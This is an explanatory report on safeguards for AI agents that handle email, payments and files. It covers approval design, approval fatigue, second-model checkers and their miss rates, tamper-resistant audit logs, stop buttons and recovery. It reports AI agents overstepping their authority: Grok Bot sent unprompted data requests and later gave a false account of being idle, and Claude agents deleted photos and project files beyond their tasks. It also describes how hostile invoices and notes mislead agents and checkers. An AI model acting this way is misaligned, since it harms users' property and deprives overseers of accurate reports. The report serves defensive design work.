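Suppose a user tells an assistant, "pay the plumber's invoice, it's somewhere in my email." Before paying, the assistant shows the user the destination account, 30417725, and notes that the user has never paid this account and paid this plumber at 12345678 last year. It then shows that the money will come from the user's current account and is for invoice 2217, received by email on 3 March, along with the user's original request.

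This allows one payment and expires in 10 minutes.
[Open invoice]   [Don't pay]   [Pay £184.00]
```

In a payment approval request, the lines about the account number are the most likely to stop payment of a forged invoice. Ordinary software should generate them from the bank's records, because a model that treated the invoice as genuine might describe the payment as routine.

Before archiving the newsletters, the assistant should show the user how many messages it would archive, for example "Archive 212 messages from 38 senders", with a list the user can open. A user who expected about 200 messages would then notice a request to archive 4,000. The request should also repeat the user's own restriction, "leave anything from the school alone".

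An approval request can describe an action exactly and still mislead the user. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hostile note makes the agent copy full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only if the request shows where the file's contents came from.

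The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer saw one of four designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
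| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell as the requests became more informative. The single statement may not have worked better than the log. After adjustment, the plausible range for its effect runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best design, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Every other request they saw was unsafe, which probably kept them alert. Someone whose assistant makes one harmful request a year has much less reason to check each one closely.

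### Tying consent to one action

An action can change after the user approves it. The assistant might retry with a different amount, or a program might replace an attachment's contents but keep its name. *Approval Laundering* (2026) uses its title phrase for cases where software executes a call without getting fresh consent or checking that the call and its effects stay within what the user approved.

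The software can freeze the tool call before asking for approval, so that the action can't change afterward. It displays the details from the frozen copy, executes that copy once, and discards it when the time limit passes. For an attachment, it should also store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. European payment rules already require something similar for most online bank payments, where the customer's authentication must be linked to a specific amount and payee. An idempotency key prevents a retry from repeating a payment the user approved once.

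Standing approvals are harder to limit precisely because the user agrees before any particular action exists. "Pay this plumber up to £200" is fairly safe if the software stores the account number and keeps a running total of the payments, but "Let the assistant pay tradespeople" leaves the model to decide who counts as a tradesperson.

### OpenAI's approval rules for dots

Dots come with built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, according to Engadget. Users can add their own rules about which actions need approval, giving a dot more or less freedom to act.

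Some actions, including purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, need consent every time. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that each approval leaves a record that may help in a dispute, and that the dot never receives the card details.

Neither custom rules nor an OpenAI dot itself can loosen the read-only limits on the dot's unprompted background research, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. The dot can still save private notes during this research, so a hostile email could lead it to save a false note that influences a later task. If the dot then acts on what it found, the action goes through what the article calls the usual safety checks, but the article doesn't explain what those checks examine or how often they fail.

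Tom's Guide suggests typing a rule into the chat that requires the user to approve the exact wording and recipients of each email before the assistant sends it. Approving one email never permits the next. This is stricter than only requiring the assistant to ask before sending, and it would be a good rule for the software to enforce.

### Approval fatigue and growing trust

People who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the coding agent's permission requests, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97 per cent. High approval rates alone are weak evidence of inattention, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9 per cent.

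In a more direct test of attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

This result suited Anthropic, which was about to make automatic decisions the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. But carelessness with someone else's project doesn't easily explain why the testers got worse during a session.

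Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss requests, and only three read requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

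Users push back on approval requests that seem important. According to Anthropic, they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, though some plans may need changes for reasons unrelated to safety. An assistant could therefore present one plan for sorting newsletters and ask separately for approval to make a payment.

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users ran about 20 per cent of their sessions with automatic approval, and those with at least 750 sessions ran more than 40 per cent that way, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research. The study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets this increase as "a steady accumulation of trust". Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as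 users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something looks unusual.

More interruptions suggest that many of these users were still paying attention. But people who distrust an agent may give up long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody's trust grew. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, and shouldn't by itself count as a wish to automate that decision. OpenAI promises that dots are less likely to ask for permission already given, which is convenient but safer for repeated archiving than for repeated payments.

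### A second model as the checker

In auto mode, Claude Code lets a second model make most approval decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps.

1. Fixed rules allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
2. For everything else, the second model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and leans towards blocking.
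3. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again, with time to reason.
4. If it still objects, the software blocks the action and gives Claude the reason, so that Claude can look for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

The checker sees only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain hostile text.

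Anthropic tested the full check on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. It let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Because the 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

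In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. The checker missed 70.3 per cent of the harmful actions it saw and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones. Overall, 81.0 per cent of harmful actions got through, partly because the checker doesn't review agents' direct edits to files inside the project. These tests were much harder than ordinary use and predate Anthropic's later improvements.

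### One harmful action in 1,000

Suppose an assistant takes 100,000 actions and one in 1,000 is harmful. The full check blocks 83 of the 100 harmful actions and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4 per cent of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. So 83 per cent of the roughly 483 actions it blocks are harmless.

In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *f* the rate at which the checker blocks harmless actions and *m* the rate at which it misses harmful ones, then

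share of alarms that are false = (1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *b*(1 − *m*)]

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. If one action in 100 were harmful, only about a third of the alarms would be false.

Anthropic also published error rates for the quick first judgement alone, which shows what a stricter check would cost.

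| Per 100,000 actions | Quick judgement alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that pass | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 8,500 | About 400 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 99% | 83% |

If the stricter setting were used for every action a coding agent takes, 8,500 false alarms would be too many, but a developer could use it for payments alone. If the same false alarm rate applied, someone whose assistant makes 20 payments a month would see fewer than two false alarms a month.

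### How far the coding evidence carries over

Fatigue probably also affects approvals for mail and money, since people can get used to tapping "allow" whatever the subject. In Hossain and colleagues' study, which didn't involve code, volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description. But a personal assistant makes far fewer payments than a coding agent runs commands, and most people understand a payment better than a line of code. Approvals for money may therefore work better than one would expect from the 13.6 per cent figure, provided the assistant doesn't also ask about minor matters such as newsletters.

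Watching an agent and interrupting it works less well for personal assistants than for coding agents. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through a long job and restore the earlier version of the files, but a user has no time to interrupt a bank transfer that takes a second.

The checker's error rates were measured on programming tasks, so they are the findings least likely to apply to mail and payments. A command that deletes a database often looks dangerous, whereas a payment to a fraudster differs from a genuine one by a few digits. A user's mailbox also contains agreements and relationships that the checker has no information about. A vendor would need to measure both error rates on mail and payments before relying on a checker for them.

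### Three policies compared

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most either asked the user very often or used an automatic reviewer that gave the user little insight or control. A third approach is to decide whether to ask based on an action's consequences, so that the agent can read and sort without asking but needs consent to send, pay or delete.

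The table roughly compares the approaches using the same 100,000 actions. The comparison assumes that 2,000 of them send or delete something or make a payment, and that these include 90 of the 100 harmful actions. For always asking, the table uses the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers and the response time for a short description. For asking based on consequence, it uses figures from Hossain and colleagues' best design.

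| Policy | Burden on the user | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ask always | 100,000 requests, or about 450 hours | About 86 |
| Ask by consequence | 2,000 requests, or about 18 hours | About 32, including 10 the user never sees |
| Let a second model decide | Few requests, since most of the 483 blocks go back to the assistant | About 17 |

These rates come from different people judging different kinds of harm, so the last two policies could easily swap ranks. If requests used a short description instead of the best design, asking by consequence would let about 60 harmful actions pass. Asking every time looks bad under almost any assumptions, because nobody will read 100,000 requests. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that when teams switch to auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

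The policies also miss different errors. A second model can catch a strange step in the middle of a long job that the user would never look at, while the user knows things the model may not, such as whether the boiler was actually repaired. It therefore makes sense to have a model check everything and also ask the user about payments, messages and permanent deletions. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes such a combination, in which an action that matches an "ask" rule still waits for the user in auto mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

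### When the checker makes the same mistake

If the user and the second model failed independently, the combined policy would let only about five of the 100 harmful actions pass. Critics of automatic checking object that the checker is also a language model. It may have learned from much the same text as the assistant, so whatever misleads one may mislead the other.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that human reviewers can miss the same dangerous commands as an automated checker, apparently because those commands look harmless. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked. If the testers' failures had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

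One safeguard is to keep misleading material away from the checker, as Anthropic does. Its checker was worse at catching actions that went too far when it could see Claude's explanations and the tool results. In tests by an outside company, none of 720 hostile instructions succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09 per cent of the time even without the check, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the checker's effectiveness. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation, and *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that an outside researcher later got attacks past auto mode in a small number of trials.

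It is better to give the checker facts that the assistant didn't supply. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Caper that first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access. Caper then shows a second model what the command did and undoes the effects if that model objects. They tested it on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but harmless hidden code.

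Without the report of effects, the checker blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins because it couldn't distinguish them from the dangerous tasks by the text alone. With the report, it blocked 1.0 per cent of the safe twins and stopped the harmful command in 84.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks. The checker must still be able to interpret the report. With a weaker model, the report greatly reduced false blocks but didn't reduce harm.

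A checker that sees only "pay the plumber's invoice" and an account number also can't tell a genuine invoice from a forged one. Software can't test a bank transfer in a sandbox, but it can look up earlier payments, and many British and European banks will check whether the payee's name matches the account. Both checks use records outside the email. If the forger's account is in another name, the mismatch can stop the payment even if the assistant and the second model both accepted the invoice as genuine.

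## Records of what the assistant did

An assistant's own account of its actions is poor evidence of what happened, even though asking for it is the easiest way for a user to check on something like a bill paid overnight. The model's only information about its past actions is the text its software puts in the context window. Its account can sound equally confident whether that text is complete, is missing something because of compaction or never included the event.

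### Grok Bot's missing morning

Employees of the security company NewCore use Grok Bot at work, connected to services such as Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and GitHub. Every request from the bot to these services passes through a gateway that NewCore makes and sells. The gateway holds the request, notifies the employee's phone, and rejects it unless the employee approves it within three minutes. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) reports that two bots made 31 unprompted requests in five days. All were attempts to read data, according to Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, and the gateway stopped every one.

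One employee gave his bot several jobs in an afternoon and declined four offers from the bot to do such work regularly. The bot replied, "I won’t set that up, and I’ll stop offering recurring check-ins," according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. Buzzarena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation* gives the times of the events that followed.

| Time | Event |
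|---|---|
| 16:14 | The employee's last conversation of the day ends |
| 07:46, next day | The bot asks to read Google Calendar |
| 07:47 | It asks for Gmail and GitHub |
| 08:03 | It asks for Notion, a note-taking service |
| From 11:13 | It tries Calendar, Gmail, Slack, Notion and GitHub |
| 17:38 | The employee asks what it has been doing, and it replies that it was idle and contacted none of these services |

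The gateway's log contained twelve requests from that morning. The bot had checked its history before denying the requests, but they came from background runs that the vendor's servers had started. According to SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié*, NewCore thinks those runs were probably missing from the history the model could read, so the denial could be false without any intent to deceive. A more capable model with the same history couldn't have listed the requests either, though it might have warned that its history could be incomplete.

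NewCore has a commercial interest in this finding, but the vendor's support staff confirmed that the background checks were a built-in feature. NewCore contacted them on 4 November, and eight days later administrators got a setting to turn the checks off, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*. The checks are still on by default. NewCore also says that only its gateway logged the calls. Customers could see no other record, but the vendor may well have one on its own servers.

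It is less clear that the bot disobeyed. NewCore's press release says the employee declined four offers of recurring check-ins. NewCore's blog, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, says he told the bot four times not to act on its own. The bot's reply fits the press release better. If the press release is right, the bot may have kept its promise not to set up a routine, while a separate feature that the conversation didn't control continued making requests.

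### What an entry should contain

An audit log is a record of the assistant's actions, written by software outside the model, that the model can't alter. Eykholt and colleagues tested two proprietary agents in 2025 and found that the logs didn't always include the agents' internal activity, such as their reasoning, their actions and the results they received. Ordinary system logs covered the agents' interactions with surrounding computer systems. Those logs can show that a file changed, but not why the agent changed it.

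For the running task, suppose the user approved a payment to the plumber's apparently new account. A useful log entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry 48: the plumber's payment |
|---|---|
| Time | 4 March, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Request | Typed by the user at 10:31: "Archive my old newsletters and pay the plumber's invoice, it's somewhere in my email" |
| Tool and arguments | Bank connector, start payment: £184.00 to account 30417725, reference "Invoice 2217", with an idempotency key |
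| Data read and its source | Amount and account number from the PDF attached to an email of 3 March; earlier payments from the bank |
| Approval | The user, by phone, at 10:42:03, for this payment only; the screen showed that the account was new |
| Result | The bank accepted the payment and returned a reference number |
| Versions | Exact versions of the model, the assistant's software, the bank connector and the approval rules |
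| Previous step | Entry 47, which looked up last year's payment to the plumber |

The request field should show what started the run, even if no person did. For Grok Bot's activity that morning, the field would have read "background check, no user request", which is what the employee wanted to know.

The source field is harder to fill in because, without information-flow control, the assistant's software can only list everything the model had read by that point. That list may include 200 newsletters, but an investigator can still use it to decide where to look.

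The software should write one log entry before it sends a payment request to the bank and another when the bank replies. If it writes an entry only after the reply and the connection fails, the bank may take the money with no record in the log. With the first entry already written, the user would see a payment with no recorded result and know to check the bank statement.

The log should also include refused and expired requests. A log of only completed actions would have contained none of Grok Bot's 31 requests. NewCore advises security teams to review the requests the gateway held for a decision as well as those people approved.

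The log should also record each compaction, with the text before and after it. That entry would show whether the summary dropped Yue's instruction not to act, which her screenshots can't establish. The log can also include the model's explanation of a step, but should label it as the model's own text.

### How a log resists alteration

An assistant that can edit its own log could remove the evidence of a mistake, and so could an attacker who controls the assistant. Eykholt and colleagues point out that OpenClaw usually runs outside a sandbox with the user's own privileges, so a hostile instruction could make it change its own settings or program files and switch off its security features. If OpenClaw also wrote the log, the attacker could switch off logging too.

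The logging software has to run outside the assistant's sandbox, under a different user account or on another machine. It should accept new entries but provide no way to change or delete old ones, which makes the log append-only. Someone with full control of the logging machine could still edit the file directly, so the software also links the entries with hashes.

A hash is the kind of short code, or fingerprint, that can tie an approval to an attachment. If H is the hash function, the software computes a code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

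*h<sub>i</sub>* = H(*h<sub>i−1</sub>*, *entry<sub>i</sub>*)

Suppose somebody changes the account number in entry 48 from 30417725 to 12345678, to make it look as if the money went to the plumber's old account. Anyone who recomputes *h*<sub>48</sub> will get a different code from the stored one. If the forger replaces the stored code too, *h*<sub>49</sub> will no longer match, so the forger would have to replace every later code in the log as well.

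A forger who can rewrite the whole file can quickly recompute every later code, so the chain alone catches only careless tampering. To catch a careful forger, the software needs to send the latest code regularly to somewhere the forger can't reach, such as the user's phone. If the phone received *h*<sub>60</sub> last night, any change to the first 60 entries will produce a code that doesn't match it. A saved code also reveals whether someone has deleted the end of the log, which the chain alone would miss because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

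Changes made before the software sends the next code can still go unnoticed. Sending a code after every payment removes most of that risk for the most important entries.

Hashes can't reveal an event that the software never logged. If the assistant pays through the bank's website and the software logs only connector calls, the chain will be intact even though it doesn't include the payment. SideKernel, for instance, doesn't yet log the outside addresses its agent contacts. An entry that was false when the software wrote it will also pass every check.

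The best way to check for missing log entries is to compare the log with someone else's records. If a payment appears on the bank statement but not in the log, either the assistant can access the bank account without being logged, someone has stolen a credential, or the user paid the bill and forgot.

### Telling the assistant's actions from the user's

The bank statement may not show whether the user or the assistant made the payment. If the assistant signed in through a browser with the user's login, the bank sees an ordinary session and records that the user paid £184. NewCore's chief executive, Zohar Alon, describes an agent of this kind as "an unsupervised process running under your identity".

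A connector that uses OAuth gives the service slightly more information, because the service can record which app received the token beside each action. But the record usually doesn't show whether the user pressed a button in that app or the assistant acted on its own, and if a thief uses a stolen token, the record still shows the app.

Monitoring software has a similar problem when an agent works from inside a trusted system. Eykholt and colleagues report that security monitoring in the IBM tests didn't flag malicious actions because they came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses.

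The remedy is to give the assistant its own identity. An OAuth extension called token exchange lets a token name both the user and the software acting for them. The mail service can then record "archived by the assistant, on behalf of the user", and the user can revoke the assistant's access without signing out of their own devices. The assistant's software can also attach the number of its own log entry to each request. If the service stores that number, an investigator can match the two records without guessing from the times.

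Services have to support this, and some may not want to. A shop that can recognise an assistant can also block it, as Amazon has done with Muse. Users may then prefer a browser session that makes the assistant look like them, which leaves no clear record of what the assistant did.

A separate identity also doesn't show what prompted the action. The service would record the payment the same way whether the user asked for it, a hostile email led to it or the vendor's servers started the run. Only the request and source fields in the assistant's own log can distinguish these cases.

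A log also can't establish who should pay for damage the assistant causes. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that whoever releases an agent should answer for the harm it causes, and compared the company to the owner of a dog that bites. Meta's terms make the user responsible for Muse's actions. A good log would help resolve a dispute between these positions only after a court or a contract had established who is liable.

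### A second copy of the user's private life

A log of everything the assistant read contains copies of the user's private data, such as invoices, bank balances and messages from a school. Deleting an email from the mailbox does not delete the copy in the log. The log would probably be more useful to a thief than the mailbox, because it combines data from several accounts and records what the user did with each message.

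Copies can also remain after the user withdraws access. Users reported that Instinct kept and summarised their emails after they revoked its access, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*, citing TechCrunch. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 21 August 2026. SC Media also reports that Instinct's terms give the company a broad, perpetual licence to train models on users' material.

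Redaction removes sensitive details before the software writes a log entry. Passwords and login codes should never go into the log, because anyone who reads it could use them. According to NewCore, a breach at Fireworks AI got worse because seemingly harmless data contained credentials, which the attackers later used. Software can recognise many access tokens by their format, but it can easily miss a password that someone typed into the middle of an email.

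Redacting too much makes the log less useful. If the entry for the plumber's payment omitted the account number, it wouldn't help anyone trace a forged invoice. A sensible compromise is to keep the details of consequential actions in full and replace the text of ordinary messages with a reference to the original and its hash. An investigator can open the original email and use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it. If the user or an attacker has deleted the email, though, the investigator can't recover its text from the hash.

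Encryption protects the log entries that are kept. The logging software can encrypt them with a public key, which can't decrypt them, while the matching private key stays on the user's phone. Someone who breaks into the logging machine next year can't read this year's entries. But the software has to run any automatic checks before it encrypts an entry, and a user who loses the phone and has no backup of the key can no longer read the log.

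Some parts of the log should be kept longer than others. Bank customers in Britain and the EU generally have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so payment entries should be kept for at least that long. The newsletter entries could be deleted after a month. Entries that record changes to the assistant's long-term memory should be kept as long as the memory itself, because an attacker may plant a false account number there long before the assistant uses it. With a shorter limit, the entry that shows where the number came from may already be deleted by then.

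Deleting old entries would normally break the hash chain. To avoid this, the software can hash each entry separately and build the chain from those hashes, then delete an entry's text but keep its hash. Someone could still recover a short entry from its hash by trying every possibility. For example, there are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, and a computer can hash them all in under a minute. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the software deletes the random number along with the text.

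The last choice is where to keep the log. Storing it on the user's device protects it from a breach at the vendor, but the device may fail, and an assistant on the same computer may be able to access the file. A cloud assistant's log usually starts on the vendor's servers, where the user has to trust the vendor to keep it private and complete. A user could keep the full encrypted log at home and send only the latest hash elsewhere. The hash is enough to detect tampering and reveals almost nothing about the contents.

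Storing references to messages instead of copies also helps protect the people who wrote to the user, who have no say in how the assistant keeps its records.

### Summaries, alerts and investigations

Hardly anyone will read a complete log, so most users need a daily summary:

```
Yesterday your assistant:
  paid      1 bill: £184.00 to an account you had never paid before
  sent      0 messages
  archived  212 newsletters
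  started   12 requests that you did not ask for (all refused)
```

Ordinary software should count the assistant's actions for the daily summary from the log. If the model wrote the summary, it could omit or invent actions, just as it can when answering a user's question. Payments should come first because readers may not get to the end. The summary should also name any new recipients of information. Cybernews describes a technology executive who discovered in October that Grok Bot had posted his personal banking information in a company Slack channel. A summary the next morning would have come too late to keep colleagues from seeing the message, but it could have helped him remove it sooner.

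Alerts work faster than reviewing records afterwards. A simple rule could warn the user when the assistant changes more than 50 messages in a minute, which would probably have caught OpenClaw early in its work on Yue's inbox. The rule would also trigger an alert whenever a user asked the assistant to archive 200 newsletters, unless it exempted batches the user had approved.

Adding more alert rules catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. Suppose the software tracks ten counts, such as messages sent and files opened, and warns the user when any of them is higher than on 99 per cent of normal days. If the counts are independent, about 10 per cent of normal days (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>) will produce at least one alert. That is roughly three days a month with a false alarm, and many users would soon ignore the alerts.

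Measuring volume also misses some problems. Grok Bot made 31 requests across two accounts in five days, which is few for an assistant in regular use. The requests stood out because no user had started them. A forged invoice may produce just one payment, which would trigger a rule about new accounts but not one about volume.

If the plumber calls two weeks later to ask for his money, the user learns that something went wrong and can use the log to find out what.

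1. The user finds the £184 on the bank statement and uses the bank's reference number to find entry 48.
2. The source field leads to the PDF and the email of 3 March. The plumber says he never sent that version of the invoice.
3. The approval field shows that the software warned the user about the new account, so the warning worked and the user overlooked it.
4. A search for 30417725 finds every other place where the assistant used the number, including any note it saved to long-term memory.
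5. A search for the email finds every run in which the model read it, in case it also contained hidden instructions.

A log shows what happened but not always why. NewCore's log recorded the time and target of each Grok Bot request and showed that no conversation had prompted it, but the company learned the reason only when the vendor's support staff explained the feature.

An engineer can sometimes find the cause of a failure by experiment. If a suspicious email may have led the assistant to forward private mail, the engineer can repeat the task in a simulated account, ten times with the email in the mailbox and ten times without it. If the assistant forwards private mail in nine of the first ten runs and none of the second ten, the email is almost certainly the cause. The test needs the same model and software as the original run, which is why the log entry includes their versions. It may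 be impossible once the vendor has retired the model.

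## Stopping a run and repairing the damage

Finding the cause of a failure can take days, and the assistant shouldn't keep working in the meantime. Stopping it isn't always easy. Yue, for example, couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone.

### A stop outside the model

When a user types "stop" into the chat, the model receives it as ordinary text. The software may hold the message until the current tool call finishes, and the model may not act on it even then. If the tool call started a program that deletes files, the program keeps deleting them even if the model stops.

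A dependable stop button controls the software around the model. It has four jobs:

1. Refuse every new tool call.
2. End every program the assistant has started, along with any programs those have started in turn.
3. Cancel queued work, such as unsent emails, scheduled payments, retries and background runs.
4. Revoke the assistant's access tokens and sign out its browser sessions.

The first step is to refuse new calls, which takes effect immediately. Revoking tokens can take longer, because some services accept a revoked token until it expires. Revocation is still necessary, because a thief with a copy of a token can use it without the assistant's software. But revoking tokens after a false alarm forces the user to reconnect every account, so a product might offer a pause button that leaves the tokens alone and a separate emergency button that revokes them.

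The button needs its own route to that software. If the stop command waits in the same queue as chat messages, a busy assistant may not get to it. A cloud assistant's button runs on the vendor's servers, so the user should also be able to revoke the assistant's access in the mail service's and the bank's settings. If the assistant runs on a home computer, disconnecting the computer from the internet prevents further emails and payments, but the assistant can still damage files on the disk, and a stop command sent from a phone can no longer reach it.

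A stop button can't recall a payment that the bank has already accepted, so the software should show the user which calls it sent in the last few minutes and which have no reply yet. A user can test the button by asking the assistant to archive 100 newsletters, pressing stop after five seconds and counting how many more messages move.

### What a ten-second delay costs

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That is about 468 files a second, so someone who needed ten seconds to notice and press stop would have lost about 4,680. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says that in the same 103 seconds Claude also deleted 7,332 files it was supposed to delete, which brings the total rate to about 539 files a second.

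Other users have stopped a deletion too late. AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol deleted almost all the files on Matt Shumer's Mac after a helper agent got the location of his home folder wrong. Shumer killed the process partway through. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Sebastien Guillemot also stopped Claude too late to save his 700 GB home folder.

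A rate limit gives people time to react. If the software allows one deletion a second, the assistant deletes 10 files during a ten-second delay instead of 4,660, and would need more than 13 hours to delete all 48,218. But a rate limit helps only if somebody is watching, so it works best with a cap on the total. The table compares three arrangements for the same project.

| Time before the stop | No limit | One deletion a second | One a second, with a pause for approval after 100 |
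|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4,660 files | 10 files | 10 files |
| 1 minute | About 28,000 files | 60 files | 60 files |
| 45 minutes | All 48,218 files | 2,700 files | 100 files |

The limit has to count deleted files rather than tool calls. Claude had written a clean-up script, and running a script takes one tool call however many files it deletes. The operating system or the sandbox can count the deletions.

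The limit would also slow legitimate work. At one deletion a second, removing the 7,332 unwanted files would have taken about two hours. A developer could exempt a disposable test folder, but the software should then check each file's actual location, because the test folder in this case contained links to the live project.

For mail, the connector can enforce a rate limit. Archiving 212 newsletters at one per second takes about three and a half minutes, which hardly matters when the user isn't waiting. Payments need a limit on the amount of money instead, since a single transfer can cause all the damage.

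### Three deletions and what came back

Three people reported large losses to Anthropic's agents in 2026, and two of them got their files back.

| | Family photos (February) | Project files (September) | Lecture notes (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Organise a desktop | Rebuild a test copy of a project | Update page numbers |
| What bypassed the trash | A terminal command | A Python script | Not reported |
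| Surviving copy | Deleted files that iCloud keeps for 30 days | No usable copy reported | Dropbox's version history |
| What came back | The photos, by the user's account | Unknown | All the documents, by the user's account |

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's computer, and approved its request to delete temporary Office files. Claude then ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. It had mistaken the folder for an empty one, according to a screenshot quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. The folder held 15 years of family photos, more than 15,000 of them according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

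Deleting files from the terminal skips the Mac's trash. iCloud had already synced the new folder structure, so the photos had disappeared there too. Davidov had no backup in Time Machine, Apple's backup software, and disk recovery tools found nothing. Apple's support staff pointed him to a feature that keeps files for 30 days after they leave iCloud Drive. When he wrote the post quoted in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, tens of thousands of files were still loading. He later said he had worked out how to get the photos back. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records the deletion as alleged and cites Davidov as the source for the recovery.

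A developer had told Claude Code to work on copies of the project files and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The eleventh had to clear out an old test copy containing 614 Windows junctions, which are folders that point elsewhere on the disk. Centrum.cz reports that the script guarded against symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but not against junctions, so it followed them into the live project and deleted what it found.

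The project used Git, software that keeps every version of a programmer's files, but the script also deleted the folders where Git stores those versions. Only an index of 7,221 file names remained, without the files' contents. Git can also send its history to another computer, such as GitHub's servers, and Reddit users said the developer should have been doing that constantly, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* says there is no firm information on how much was recovered. The only evidence for the incident is the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

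William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a set of notes from 2023. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that Claude asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, and that he did. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* also reports the recovery. The public evidence is Baude's account and his screenshot.

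Davidov and Baude both relied on an older copy, stored on a company's servers, that the agent's command hadn't removed. An assistant signed in to iCloud or Dropbox through a browser might be able to delete that copy too. A backup is much safer if the assistant has no credential that can erase it.

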